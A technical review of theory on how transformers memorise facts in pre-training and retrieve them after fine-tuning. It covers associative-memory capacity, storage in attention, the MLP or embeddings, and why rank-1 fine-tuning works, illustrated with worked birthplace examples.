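The middle term measures how much the step moves towards $W^*$. If one holds fixed which neurons are active and where attention goes, every score is a linear function of the MLP weights, and cross-entropy is a convex function of the scores. A convex function lies above all its tangents. The slope towards $W^*$ must therefore be at least as large as the difference in loss between $W_t$ and $W^*$. Since $W^*$ comes within $\epsilon = 0.0001$ of the floor,

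$$\langle\nabla\mathcal{L}_t,\,W_t-W^*\rangle \;\ge\; \mathcal{L}_t - H - \epsilon.$$

The last term accounts for overshooting. Xu and Chen bound it by $64\eta^2\mathcal{L}_t$, which is at most $\kappa\eta\mathcal{L}_t$ when $\eta \le \kappa/64$. Together, these bounds give

$$D_{t+1}^2 \;\le\; D_t^2 - (2-\kappa)\,\eta\,\mathcal{L}_t + 2\eta\,(H+\epsilon).$$

Adding up this inequality over $T$ steps cancels all the intermediate distances, because each appears once on either side. This is the telescoping sum. Only the first and last distances remain, and dropping the last one, which cannot be negative, leaves

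$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\mathcal{L}_t \;\le\; \frac{D_0^2}{(2-\kappa)\,\eta\,T} + \frac{2}{2-\kappa}\,(H+\epsilon),$$

where $D_0$ is the distance at the start of the third stage. The first term vanishes as $T$ grows. The factor in the second is at most $1+\kappa$, which explains where the expression $(1+\kappa)H$ in the theorem comes from.

In the small instance, the floor is $H = 0.154$. If $D_0^2 = 10$, $\kappa = 0.1$ and $\eta = 0.1/64$, the bound on the average loss after a million steps is 0.166, of which the starting distance contributes 0.003. More steps would barely lower the bound. Bringing it closer to the floor would require a smaller $\kappa$, and with it a smaller learning rate.

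The starting distance also determines how long the third stage takes. The reference weights contain a large negative entry for each combination of an answer and somebody else's name, so $D_0^2$ grows with the square of the number of facts. When facts far outnumber templates, doubling the number of facts roughly quadruples the bound on the number of steps. The bound is a proven upper limit, and real training may need far fewer steps.

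The factor of two matters because attention keeps changing during this stage, so $W^*$ has to fit the data under any attention proportions that could arise. On the input "context, Noether, was born in", the template pushes the "Warsaw" neurons up and Noether pushes them down. If the subject gets at least half as much attention as the template, its weight is at least 1/3, and the template's weight, including the residual connection, is at most 5/3. The template then pushes the neurons up by at most $6 \times 5/3 = 10$ and Noether pushes them down by at least $36 \times 1/3 = 12$, so they stay below zero. With much less attention on the subject, the reference weights would fail to distinguish people who share a template.

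The printed proof needs two corrections, neither of which changes the form of the result. First, the common factor of the reference weights contains $\ln(d\epsilon/(1-\epsilon))$, which is practically zero for $d = 10{,}000$. The fraction $\epsilon/(1-\epsilon)$ seems to be upside down, since $\ln(d(1-\epsilon)/\epsilon)$ is 18.4 and gives the right token the intended probability. Second, the constant 64 assumes that $\lambda$ is at most about $2\sqrt m$. With the experimental values $\lambda = 200$ and $m = 100$, the constant would be 6,400, and the learning rate would have to be a hundred times smaller.

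### What the neurons contain afterwards

The weights do not have to reach $W^*$, and they end up different from it in one way that matters a great deal for questions. The reference weights for "Warsaw" have no component along Curie. They distinguish her sentences only by the presence of a template and the absence of the other people. A network with these weights would complete all six sentences, but on the question "Curie, format token" every city would score zero. Lowering the templates' scores would not help, because Curie would still add nothing to the score for "Warsaw".

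Gradient descent, by contrast, gives "Warsaw" a positive component along Curie, as the table for the second stage showed. The proof shows that this component is at least of order $\ln d/\lambda$ in the answer neurons that respond to the fact's sentences, and that it lasts until the end of pre-training. The smallest constant in the argument is 1/6, which gives a weight of about 0.008 for $d = 10{,}000$ and $\lambda = 200$. If all the neurons in the group had this weight, the score would be 1.5 per unit of Curie in the mixture.

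An answer neuron thus has a component along its subject and components along the templates in which the fact appeared. The evidence for the template components is slightly weaker, because the gradient raises them as long as the completion is uncertain, but the lemmas give only an upper bound on them. In the small instance, "Warsaw" and "Erlangen" both respond to "was born in", because Curie and Noether share this template, so only the subject distinguishes the two cities. The template neurons have components along the subjects they followed and gain none along any template.

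Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, arrived at a similar arrangement by hand. To show that a one-layer attention-only transformer can memorise a set of facts, they set the query and key weights to zero, which makes attention uniform, and chose the value matrix

$$W_V = \sum_{(s,r,a)} \phi(a)\phi(s)^{\top} + \phi(a)\phi(r)^{\top},$$

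where $\phi$ stands for a token's embedding. If each template in the small instance counts as its own relation, "Curie, was born in" gives "Warsaw" a score of 1.5, "Erlangen" 0.5 and the other two cities zero. The right answer wins because it alone has a link to both the subject and the relation. This would fail if Curie had also worked in Paris and another person in the data had been born there. The construction shows that such weights exist, whereas Xu and Chen show that training leads to weights with the same two kinds of link.

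Their result is hard to reconcile with their remark that the training order discourages the model from memorising a direct link between subject and answer. The component of "Warsaw" along Curie is such a link, and their lemmas guarantee that it exists.

The gradient supports only part of the remark. After "context, Curie", the correct output is a template, so any probability the network gives to "Warsaw" there weakens the link. In the table for the second stage, this effect subtracts 0.25 from the 0.94 the completions add. With thousands of possible outputs instead of 16, the initial probability of "Warsaw" is much lower, and the subtraction is negligible at first. Later, the templates score so much higher after a bare subject that "Warsaw" again gets very little probability, and the weakening becomes small again. The training order therefore does not prevent the link from forming, but it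 does make the network produce a template when it sees a subject alone. This fits the other half of the remark, that the network falters when the template is missing.

### Earlier results for the last token

Most earlier theory on this subject considered a different training task, in which the network predicts only the last token of each sequence.

In *Scan and Snap*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2023) gave one of the first analyses of how attention develops in such a setting. They analyzed a one-layer transformer without an MLP and found that training gradually shifts attention towards tokens that are distinct, meaning that they appear with particular continuations, and that often occur with the last token of the input. Tokens that appear with all kinds of continuations lose attention. They also concluded that a large dataset helps, because a token that looks distinct in a few examples can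 turn out to have many different continuations when there are more examples. Xu and Chen adopted two of this paper's simplifications, the single matrix $Z$ and the orthogonal embeddings.

In the artificial language, the context is a common token in this sense, and attention moves away from it in both analyses, but for different reasons. Without the pair "context → end", the model would not wrongly predict an ending token, and the two-step mechanism could not start. Xu and Chen list other earlier proofs as following training from start to finish. Each covers attention without an MLP, an MLP with uniform attention, or a purely linear model.

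The choice of task also affects how the network responds to a question. Training on the last token alone would leave only the six completions in the small instance. Under the same assumptions as in the table, the first step would raise the score of "Warsaw" on "Curie, format token" by 0.47, in units of $\eta\lambda^2/(mn)$, and no other token's score would rise. The network would answer correctly without any fine-tuning. With next-token prediction, "Warsaw" gains 0.34 and each of Curie's two templates gains 0.84, so the network responds with a template. In this example, learning to predict the templates accounts for the entire gap between completing a sentence and answering a question.

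## How many facts the weights can hold, and where

Xu and Chen's orthogonal embeddings need more dimensions than there are facts. Real models store far more facts than their embeddings have dimensions, so the vectors of different tokens must overlap. The number of facts a network can hold depends on how much these vectors can overlap before retrieval fails. The simplest case is an associative memory, in which a single matrix stores all the input-output pairs.

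### Interference in one matrix

Suppose that such a matrix stores three birthplaces. Every name has a vector $e$ of length 1, and every city has a vector $u$ of length 1. Any two names have a dot product of 0.1, and so do any two cities, so the vectors are nearly at right angles. The matrix is

$$W = u_{\text{Warsaw}}\,e_{\text{Curie}}^{\top} + u_{\text{Ulm}}\,e_{\text{Einstein}}^{\top} + u_{\text{Erlangen}}\,e_{\text{Noether}}^{\top}.$$

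Multiplying $W$ by Curie's vector gives $u_{\text{Warsaw}} + 0.1\,u_{\text{Ulm}} + 0.1\,u_{\text{Erlangen}}$. A city's score is its dot product with this result, which is 1.02 for Warsaw and 0.21 for each of the other two. Warsaw scores highest, but the other two pairs also contribute to the result. With orthogonal vectors, the scores would be 1, 0 and 0.

More pairs cause more leakage. Random vectors of length 1 in $d$ dimensions have dot products of about $1/\sqrt d$, positive as often as negative. Each unrelated pair therefore adds about $1/d$ to or subtracts it from a city's score, and because the signs vary, the total for $N$ pairs grows only like $\sqrt N/d$. Nichani and colleagues calculate the margin by which the right answer beats one particular wrong answer. Its average is 1, and its variance is

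$$\frac{2}{d}+\frac{1}{d^2}+\frac{2(N-2)}{d^2}.$$

For $d = 100$, this gives the following values. The last column treats the margin as normally distributed.

| Pairs stored | Standard deviation of the margin | Wrong answers that beat the right one, per query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.00003 |
| 300 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 0.47 | 16 |

Orthogonal vectors would let the same matrix store 100 pairs without interference, but a 101st vector could not be orthogonal to all the others. Random vectors interfere slightly but let the matrix store many more pairs. Nichani and colleagues prove that the matrix very probably retrieves every pair correctly if $d^2$ exceeds $N$ by a factor that grows only as a power of $\ln N$. Capacity therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights, $d^2$, rather than the number of dimensions, $d$. By the same measure, a matrix of rank $m$ can store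 about $md$ pairs. A single step of gradient descent produces the matrix if the loss is the negative sum of the right answers' scores.

The theorem requires every input to have a different answer. If 500 people were born in Warsaw and 500 in Ulm, Ulm's score for Curie would be the sum of 500 overlaps, each about 0.1 in size. That sum has a standard deviation of 2.2, so it would often exceed Warsaw's score. When many inputs share an answer, the capacity can fall to about $d$ pairs.

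An MLP avoids this by suppressing small overlaps. In Nichani and colleagues' construction, the neurons together compute roughly

$$F(e_x) \approx \sum_{x'} u_{f(x')}\,(e_x\cdot e_{x'})^k,$$

where $f(x')$ is the right answer for $x'$. With $k = 3$, an overlap of 0.1 shrinks to 0.001, while the overlap of a vector with itself stays 1. An MLP with $m$ neurons can store about $md$ pairs, again up to logarithmic factors, even if many of them share an answer. The proof covers neurons with a polynomial activation function. In experiments with ReLU neurons, the largest number of pairs that a trained MLP recalled with 99% accuracy also grew in proportion to $md$, apart from a logarithmic factor. That factor disappeared when there were only 32 possible answers.

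### The exact limit for a matrix

The logarithmic factors make a practical difference. Nichani and colleagues need $d^2$ to be at least a constant times $N(\ln N)^4$, and for 1,000 pairs $(\ln N)^4$ is already 2,277. Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, found the exact threshold for random Gaussian vectors:

$$d^2 = 2N\ln N.$$

If $d^2$ is above this value by any fixed percentage, some matrix retrieves all the pairs with a probability that approaches 1 as $N$ grows, but no matrix does if $d^2$ is below it by any fixed percentage.

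The right answer has a score of about 1, and each competitor's score varies around zero with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt N/d$. The right answer must beat the largest of $N$ such scores, which is typically $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ standard deviations above zero, and this is where the logarithm in the formula comes from. Setting that largest score, $\sqrt{2N\ln N}/d$, equal to 1 gives the threshold.

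The plain sum of products stores fewer pairs than the best possible matrix. Barnfield and colleagues show that the plain sum works when $d^2$ is above $8N\ln N$. To lower the constant from 8 to 2, they store most pairs as a plain sum in a large block of coordinates and use a small reserved block to correct the pairs that come out wrong. For $d = 100$, the formulas give about 230 pairs for the plain sum and 750 for the best matrix, although the theorems strictly apply only in the limit of large $N$.

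A matrix can hold more pairs if the right answer only has to score near the top. Barnfield and colleagues study a criterion under which the right answer must score higher than the average of the strongest competitors, for instance the strongest tenth. The capacity is then proportional to $d^2$, with no logarithmic factor. For the strongest tenth, their formula gives $0.246\,d^2$, or about 2,460 pairs for $d = 100$, though a vanishing share of the pairs may fail the criterion. A network with several layers might be able to use this rougher result, because later layers could refine it.

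### Storing facts in attention or in the MLP

To look up a fact, a transformer also has to find the subject and the relation in the text and combine them. In Nichani and colleagues' task, both appear among noise tokens. There are $S$ subjects and $R$ relations, so there are $SR$ facts. Each sequence closes with an end token, and the network has to predict only the answer that follows. Each relation has its own set of at most $D$ possible answers.

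The network has one layer with $H$ attention heads. Each head mixes the tokens in its own proportions, using key, query and value matrices that reduce the vectors to $d_h$ dimensions. The heads have $4Hdd_h$ weights in total, and the MLP has $2md$.

Both of their constructions use the keys and queries as a filter. Each head is responsible for a subset of the subjects and relations, and the product of its key and query matrices is approximately

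$$\beta\sum_{z}\varphi(z)\,\varphi(\text{end})^{\top},$$

where $z$ runs over the subset, $\varphi$ denotes a token's embedding, and $\beta$ is a large number. The end token always comes last and supplies the query, so a token in the subset gets a high attention score and noise gets a low one. This matrix is an associative memory too and can therefore hold only a limited number of tokens. To cover all subjects and relations, the heads' dimensions must add up to at least $S + R$, apart from logarithmic factors.

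The first construction has no MLP and stores the facts in the value matrices, which link each subject and each relation to all of its answers. Only "Ulm" is linked to both "Einstein" and "was born in", because no answer belongs to two relations. Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan used the same two links in their hand-built network, but Nichani and colleagues add the filter and let the embeddings overlap. The sum of all the answers to one relation must still be decodable in $d$ dimensions, so $d$ must be at least about the larger of $R$ and $D$.

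Nichani and colleagues summarise this result by saying that the model reaches perfect accuracy once the number of attention weights is proportional to the number of facts. Their theorem supports this only if each relation has no more possible answers than there are relations, and there are at least as many subjects as relations. For example, 1,000 people and 10 relations with 1,000 possible answers each give 10,000 facts, but $d$ must be about 1,000 and the heads' dimensions must add up to about 1,010. Each of the four kinds of attention matrix then has about a million weights, even without the logarithmic factors.

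In the second construction, attention passes on only the sum $\varphi(s) + \varphi(r)$, and the MLP looks up the answer. This requires $md$ to be at least about $SR$, but $d$ can be very small. The number of neurons must also be at least the number of facts that share the most common answer. With 1,000 people and 10 relations, the number of MLP weights in this construction is proportional to the number of facts.

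Trained networks also seem able to store facts in both attention and the MLP. Nichani and colleagues trained networks of many shapes and found that the largest number of facts a network could learn was proportional to its total number of weights. With 32 subjects, 32 relations and 8 answers per relation, they could shift weights from the MLP to attention while keeping accuracy near 100%. They could shift weights the other way only to a point, because attention must stay large enough to filter out the noise.

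No storage method can do much better. Suppose that each of $N$ inputs has one of $M$ possible answers, chosen at random, and that a learner may write down $B$ bits about them. Nichani and colleagues prove that the learner can reach zero loss only if

$$B \ge N\log_2 M.$$

A table of 1,000 people with 1,000 possible birthplaces needs about 10,000 bits. If some inputs are much more common than others, a memory too small for the whole table does best by storing those first. For the task with subjects and relations, the bound is $SR\log_2 D$ bits plus a smaller term for learning which answers belong to each relation. The matrix memory comes close to the first bound, since each of its weights needs only about $\log d$ bits of precision. The count covers only the attention and MLP weights, and it assumes the embeddings are fixed in advance and contain nothing about the facts.

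### Learning the relation before the subject

Nichani and colleagues also analyze how a simplified version of this network learns. It has one attention head without a softmax, no MLP and orthogonal embeddings, and the weights within each matrix all start at the same small positive value. They prove that under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the loss eventually approaches zero.

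Before it gets there, the network goes through a stage in which its answer depends only on the relation. Asked for the capital of France, it spreads its probability over all capitals, whatever the country. Nichani and colleagues regard this as a form of hallucination, since the answer is plausible but usually false. The stage occurs because each relation appears in more sequences than each subject. With 1,000 subjects and 10 relations, each relation occurs in a tenth of the sequences and each subject in a thousandth. The weights for relations therefore receive much larger gradients and grow first, while those for subjects and noise stay close to zero.

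The proof requires at least $8R\sqrt{2D}$ subjects and many noise tokens. In the paper's experiment with 16 subjects, 4 relations and 8 answers per relation, the loss started at $\ln 32 = 3.47$, paused at $\ln 8 = 2.08$, and then fell to zero. The theorem would require 128 subjects here, so the intermediate stage, the pause at $\ln 8$, also occurs with far fewer subjects than the theorem covers. A head with softmax and random embeddings went through a similar stage.

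This result does not carry over directly to Xu and Chen's language, where all templates express the same relation. A network that used only the template there could predict that an answer comes next, but not which city it is.

### Storing facts in the embeddings

If training can change the embeddings, they can store the facts, so attention and the MLP don't have to. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) construct a network in which each subject's embedding contains its answers and the MLP only selects the right one.

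Their task has $N$ subjects and $R$ relations, and all relations draw on the same $N$ answers. "Ulm" could be both a birthplace and a place of death, which would break the construction that stores facts in the value matrices. They prove that a one-layer transformer can recall all $NR$ facts with

$$d = 6R\log_2 N + 1$$

dimensions and an MLP whose width is proportional to $R\log N$. The embeddings of different answers must be distinguishable, and the proof shows that codes of $6\log_2 N$ entries, each $+1$ or $-1$, are long enough. The dot product of two different codes is then at most three quarters of the dot product of a code with itself.

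A smaller example shows how the selection works. Let the code for Ulm be $(1, 1)$ and the code for Princeton $(1, -1)$, and let "was born in" be relation 1 and "died in" relation 2. Einstein's embedding places the two codes next to each other and adds a zero:

$$(1,\ 1,\ 1,\ -1,\ 0).$$

The embedding of "died in" is $(0, 0, 0, 0, 2)$. Attention adds the two vectors, which gives $(1, 1, 1, -1, 2)$. For each block $\ell$, the MLP computes the penalty $f_\ell = 2|\ell - j|$, where $j$ is the relation number in the last entry, and replaces each entry $v$ of the block by

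$$\max(0,\,v-f_\ell)-\max(0,\,-v-f_\ell).$$

The penalty is 2 for the first block, so both of its entries become zero. It is 0 for the second block, which passes through unchanged. The output is $(1, -1)$, the code for Princeton.

The embedding table stores the facts, such as where each person was born or died, and the MLP does not depend on them. With 4,096 subjects and 16 relations, the formula gives $d = 1{,}153$, so the table has 4.7 million entries for 65,536 facts. Ravfogel and colleagues say that the total number of parameters is similar to that of an associative memory. The construction does not contradict the lower bound, because the bound excludes the embeddings. It moves the parameters into the embedding table, where the network needs to read only one row per token, which can save computation.

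In the easier task, where each relation has separate answers, the embeddings can store all the facts. Ravfogel and colleagues give each answer an embedding that consists of a code for its subject followed by a code for its relation. Attention only has to add the vectors of the subject and the relation, and the sum is the embedding of the right answer. This takes $6\log_2(NR)$ dimensions and no MLP. However, this construction requires that no two subjects share an answer, which Nichani and colleagues do not assume. If Curie and another person were both born in Warsaw, the single token "Warsaw" would need two embeddings.

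The experiments suggest that training finds solutions of this kind. Ravfogel and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with uniform attention on random facts about 4,096 subjects. With trainable embeddings, it learned up to 16 relations perfectly with 128 dimensions, far fewer than the formula requires. With frozen random embeddings, it needed 512 dimensions for 16 relations. When they varied the number of subjects $N$ and kept 8 relations, the required dimension grew like $\log N$ with trainable embeddings. With frozen embeddings, it grew in proportion to $N$ if the MLP had 64 neurons, and roughly in proportion to $\sqrt N$ if the MLP had $4d$ neurons. Both frozen-embedding results are what one would expect if $md$ has to be proportional to the number of facts.

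To find out what the MLP had learned, the experimenters froze it after training and invented new random facts. For each relation, they had already fitted a linear map that reads the answer from a subject's embedding. They calculated new subject embeddings from which the same maps would read the new answers, and put these into the network without further training. The frozen MLP answered many questions about the new facts correctly. An MLP that had memorised the old pairs could not have done this, so this one must have worked largely as a general selector. In networks trained with frozen embeddings, the same procedure gave an accuracy near chance. The experimenters had to write the new answers into the embeddings themselves, so the result doesn't show how a model learns new facts.

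The errors of networks that are too small support the same conclusion. With 48 dimensions and 16 relations, a network with trainable embeddings answered 59% of the questions correctly. In 84% of its errors, it gave the answer to a different question about the same subject, compared with 0.37% expected by chance. The share was 39% for a network with frozen embeddings and similar accuracy. In the intermediate stage described by Nichani and colleagues, the network instead uses the relation and ignores the subject. Doing so could not help here, because all relations share the same answers.

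Ravfogel and colleagues also trained a one-layer language model with 7.3 million parameters on sentences about real people, companies, films, buildings and programming languages, with five wordings for each relation. A linear map recovered the right answer from the subject's embedding in 71% of cases, but from the layer's output at the same position in only 52%. They explain the drop by noting that the network is trained to predict the next word of the template at the subject's position, so its output there does not need to preserve the answer.

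Large models seem to hold the answers mostly outside their input embeddings. Ravfogel and colleagues tested two Llama models and a Qwen model on facts that each model could demonstrably recall. At the best layer, about three quarters of the way through the network, a linear map from the subject's vector ranked the answer's first token highest in 53% to 55% of cases, compared with 14% to 18% for always guessing the most common answer. Accuracy was lower at the input embeddings. The earlier layers must therefore add much of this information to the subject's vector, which fits Meng and colleagues' finding that MLPs retrieve facts at the subject's position. The measurement does not show whether the model uses the information.

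### Does storage need an MLP?

Xu and Chen conclude from an experiment that a transformer needs an MLP to acquire facts. The experiment compared four networks on 1,000 facts, using random 50-dimensional embeddings and the sentences without a context.

| Network | Loss after pre-training |
|---|---|
| Standard attention and MLP | 0.8064 |
| Uniform attention and MLP | 0.8068 |
| Simplified network | 0.8200 |
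| Attention only | 5.5875 |
| Lowest possible loss | 0.8047 |

The conclusion is too strong as a general statement. Nichani and colleagues prove that attention alone can store facts if it has enough dimensions and heads. Ravfogel and colleagues give a second construction without an MLP, in which each of $R$ heads extracts the answer to one relation from the subject's embedding. Neither result implies that training would find such weights on this task.

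The attention-only network may have been too small. If attention treats all subjects alike, a single head is close to a linear memory that maps subjects to answers. By Barnfield and colleagues' threshold, such a memory needs a $d$ of about 118 to store 1,000 pairs, and can store only about 230 pairs when $d = 50$. They also conjecture a finite-size correction that would lower the required $d$ to about 90, still well above 50. Nichani and colleagues' construction suggests that about 20 heads with 50 dimensions each could hold all the answers, ignoring logarithmic factors that may be large.

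The MLPs probably had many more weights than the attention heads. Xu and Chen do not state the MLPs' width in this experiment, but they attribute the MLP's advantage to its number of parameters. If the simplified network had 100 neurons per output, as in their other experiments, the neurons for the 1,000 answers alone would have 5 million weights. The four matrices of a full-size attention head together have 10,000. The comparison therefore does not separate the effect of having an MLP from the effect of having more weights.

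Limited capacity for facts cannot fully explain the loss of 5.59, however, because a predictor that stores no facts can do better. The target is one of five templates in half of the training pairs and one of 1,000 answers in the other half. A predictor that ignored its input and always gave each template a probability of 10% and each answer 0.05% would have a loss of 4.95. A predictor that used its input only to determine whether the target was a template or an answer would reach 4.26.

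A likely reason is that the network has to predict the template. When the input is a subject alone, attention has only one token to mix. Unless the network has bias terms, which Xu and Chen's formulas do not include, every score is then a linear function of the subject's vector. For the network to prefer a template to some other token after every subject, the difference between the two scores, which is also linear, would have to be positive for all 1,000 subjects. A linear function that is positive for one vector is negative for the opposite vector, and 1,000 random vectors in 50 dimensions point in all directions. A linear function that is positive for all of them normally exists only in about 500 dimensions or more. As with the people born in Warsaw and Ulm, the obstacle is that a linear memory is bad at giving many inputs the same output. An MLP can do this easily because its neurons are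 not linear.

If the network spread its probability evenly over the roughly 2,000 tokens that could follow a subject, its loss on the templates would be 7.6. The reported average would then imply a loss of about 3.6 on the answers, far below the 6.9 expected from guessing at random among 1,000 cities. Attention would have learned a good deal about the facts, though not enough to complete the sentences reliably. Xu and Chen report only the average, so this split is a guess. They also give the training settings for the other three networks but not for this one, so it may also have been poorly optimised. Nichani and colleagues' task avoids the difficulty with templates, because the network has to predict only the answer and every input ends with the same token.

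Capacity is an even weaker explanation for why the MLP with uniform attention fails once the sentences include a context. The context adds no facts, so an MLP that was large enough to store the facts before is still large enough. Xu and Chen report this failure but give no figures for it.

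## How stored facts are retrieved after fine-tuning

A network that can store all the facts can still fail to retrieve one when the question has an unfamiliar form. In Xu and Chen's language, the question about Marie Curie consists of "Curie" and the format token, which never appears in pre-training. Before fine-tuning, this token carries no information to the network, so its output can depend only on the name.

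### The question before fine-tuning

Attention first mixes the vectors of the subject token and the format token, which comes last. The proportions depend on the product of the matrix $Z$ and the format token's vector. Pre-training changes this product only for tokens that come last in some training input. The format token never does, so its product keeps its tiny random starting value. Xu and Chen show that the subject therefore gets between 0.95 and 1.05 times as much attention as the format token. After the residual connection adds the format token's vector again, the MLP receives about $0.5\,s + 1.5\,p$, where $s$ is the subject's vector and $p$ the format token's. Xu and Chen claim that attention stays balanced throughout fine-tuning, but they calculate this only for the start. Later steps should not change the balance much, because fine-tuning is short and each step changes the attention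 scores by an amount that contains the factor $1/d$.

In the MLP, "Curie" activates both the "Warsaw" neurons and the neurons for her two templates. With the hand-picked weights for the small instance, the templates outweigh "Warsaw" 4 to 1.

The templates' lead has a practical limit. If a template's weight along "Curie" exceeds that of "Warsaw" by $\ln d/\lambda$, the template leads by $2\ln d$ in score on the training input "context, Curie", where the subject has a weight of 2. For $d = 10{,}000$, this lead is 18.4. All the wrong tokens together then have a probability of about $1/d$, so there is almost no gradient to increase the lead further. On the question, the subject has a weight of only 0.5, so the same difference in weight gives a lead of 4.6. Fine-tuning has to remove a lead of about this size.

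Before fine-tuning, the other cities score 0 on the question about Curie, so the network would answer correctly if it had to choose among cities only. It actually answers "was born in", which names no city. Xu and Chen count this as a hallucination, although the answer contains no false statement about Curie.

### One step on three questions

To show what fine-tuning changes, we add a third frequent fact to the small instance, that Max Planck was born in Kiel. Planck appears with the templates "was born in" and "is a native of". Five people need exactly 16 tokens, so $d = 16$ is still enough, and the same rules determine the hand-picked weights. The fine-tuning set contains the questions about Curie, Einstein and Planck, and the test set contains the rare facts about Noether and Bohr. Each template appeared with two of the three people in the fine-tuning set.

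On each of the three questions, the network gives both of the person's templates a probability of 44% and the right city 2%. The gradient formula is the same as in pre-training, so the "was born in" neurons move away from the questions about Curie and Planck, where their token is a wrong answer. Both of these inputs contain the format token with a weight of 1.5, so the two changes add up along $p$. Averaged over the three questions, and in units of $\eta_f\lambda/m$, where $\eta_f$ is the fine-tuning learning rate, the weights change as follows:

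| Neurons | Along the format token | Along "Curie" | Along "Noether" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "was born in" | −0.44 | −0.07 | 0 |
| "Warsaw" | +0.49 | +0.16 | 0 |
| "Erlangen" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The "Erlangen" neurons do not change at all, because their negative weights along the other people keep them inactive on all three questions.

With $\lambda = 200$, $m = 100$ and a learning rate of 0.0125, a single step changes the scores like this:

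| Question | Fine-tuned on | Highest template | Right city | Probability of the right city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curie | yes | 4 → 0.5 | 1 → 5.1 | 2% → 91% |
| Noether | no | 4 → 0.7 | 1 → 1 | 4% → 15% |

The numbers for Bohr are the same as for Noether. The network now answers all five questions correctly, including two that it was never trained on. For Noether, the score of "Erlangen" has not changed, but it is now the highest because the score of "was born in" has dropped below it.

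The right city scores highest but has a probability of only 15%, because fourteen other tokens with a score of 0 share most of the rest. Xu and Chen count this as correct, because their measure of error depends only on which token scores highest. A chatbot that samples its next token from these probabilities would usually output something else. The guarantee can be even weaker in a larger network. With 10,000 outputs and the smallest link between subject and answer that the pre-training proof allows, the right city would score about 0.8 and have a probability of about 0.02%. Trained networks may do much better than the theorem guarantees.

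### The general result

Xu and Chen's Proposition 3 gives the sizes of these changes for any number of facts. On $\beta N_f$ fine-tuning questions, the first gradient has four important components, shown here without constants:

| Neurons | Direction | Size | Effect of the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | Format token | $\lambda/(m\lvert R\rvert)$ | Weight falls |
| Templates | Subject | $\lambda/(m\beta N_f)$ | Weight falls |
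| Answers in the fine-tuning set | Format token | $\lambda/(m\beta N_f)$ | Weight rises |
| Answers in the fine-tuning set | Their own subject | $\lambda/(m\beta N_f)$ | Weight rises |

The first component is larger because many people share a template. About $\beta N_f K/|R|$ of the questions concern a person who appeared with a given template, and on each of them the network gives that template a probability of about $1/K$. Averaging over all $\beta N_f$ questions gives about $1/|R|$. Each city is the right answer to only one question, so its share is $1/(\beta N_f)$. With 3,000 questions and 30 templates, each template falls along the format token about a hundred times as fast as any single answer rises.

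The proof uses a learning rate of order $m|R|\ln d/\lambda^2$. One step then lowers every template's weight along the format token by about $\ln d/\lambda$, which is enough to cancel the templates' lead if the constant is right. Xu and Chen conclude that after this step the right answer scores higher than every other token, including the templates. This holds for all subjects, including those outside the fine-tuning set.

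The small instance leaves out one difficulty, because all the neurons of a token have the same weights there. In a trained network, the question about Curie may activate only 40% of the "was born in" neurons, and the step changes only those. A question about Noether may activate others, which would still push the output toward the template. The proof therefore requires each template neuron to respond to at least $0.15\,\beta N_f K/|R|$ of the people in the fine-tuning set. This is one reason the theorem requires far more fine-tuning questions than templates.

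### Suppressing templates or triggering them

In the proof for full fine-tuning, the weights along the format token become negative, so the token switches the template neurons off. If it switched them on, the network would be even more likely to answer "was born in". Some of Xu and Chen's wording suggests that the token comes to activate these neurons. Their summary of the mechanism calls the format token a "trigger" for the relation features, and an earlier version of the paper says that template neurons "rapidly learn the format".

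In sentence completion, the template in "context, Curie, was born in" lowers the scores of all templates, since one has already appeared, and raises the scores of the cities that followed it in training. Fine-tuning teaches the format token to lower the score of every template that the fine-tuning set covers, meaning every template with which someone in the set appeared, but to raise the scores of only the cities in that set. Xu and Chen prove that under full fine-tuning an answer outside the set cannot gain any weight along the format token, so the format token can help retrieve Noether's city only by lowering template scores.

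One could check this interpretation on any trained model by recording the answer scores for unseen people before and after fine-tuning. If fine-tuning suppresses competing answers, their scores should fall while the right answer's score stays about the same. If the format token triggers stored knowledge more directly, the right answer's score should rise.

### Why a rank-1 update is enough

The same imbalance explains why low-rank fine-tuning can work. Every question changes a neuron's weights by a multiple of $0.5\,s + 1.5\,p$. All the questions share the format token, but each subject occurs in only one. Apart from tiny remainders, the gradient of the MLP's weights is therefore

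$$G = v_p\,p^{\top} + \sum_j v_j\,s_j^{\top},$$

where $v_p$ lists the changes of all the neurons along the format token and $v_j$ lists their changes along subject $j$. The first term has rank 1. In the example with three questions, it accounts for 92% of the sum of the squared entries. With 300 questions and the same probabilities, it would account for 99.8%, because the changes along the format token accumulate while those along the subjects stay separate.

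A rank-1 update moves all the neurons along one common direction. It cannot independently strengthen "Warsaw" along Curie and "Ulm" along Einstein, but it can lower every template along the format token, which is enough to retrieve facts about people not seen in fine-tuning. Xu and Chen use a new rank-1 matrix at every step, so the total change can have a higher rank. Common methods such as LoRA limit the rank of the total change.

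The theorem nevertheless requires much more data for low-rank fine-tuning, where $\beta N_f$ must be at least of order $m|R|^2$, than for full fine-tuning, where it must be at least of order $|R|$. The extra factor of $m|R|$ comes from a cautious estimate. The best rank-1 approximation of $G$ differs from $v_p\,p^{\top}$, and Xu and Chen bound the total difference over all neurons by a constant times $\lambda/\sqrt{m\beta N_f}$. They then require this total to be smaller than the intended change to a single template neuron, $\lambda/(m|R|)$. Solving for $\beta N_f$ gives the order $m|R|^2$.

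Such a comparison would be fair only if the whole error fell on one neuron. A template's score depends on the average over its $m$ neurons, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the average error is at most $1/\sqrt m$ times the total. This alone would reduce the requirement to order $|R|^2$. Xu and Chen also think their bound is probably loose. An earlier version of the theorem required only $|R|\max\{1, m/\lambda\}$. For $m = 100$ and $\lambda = 200$, that is no more than full fine-tuning requires.

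Their experiment agrees with the more optimistic view. With 30 templates, they compared the two methods at five sizes of the fine-tuning set, including 10, 15, 20 and 40. As the set grew, full fine-tuning reached accuracies of 20%, 38%, 61%, 91% and 100%. Low-rank fine-tuning reached 21% at the smallest size and matched full fine-tuning at the others. For 100 neurons per token, $m|R|^2$ would be 90,000. The theorem does not specify the constant, but no plausible constant would make 90,000 a good estimate of what the method needs.

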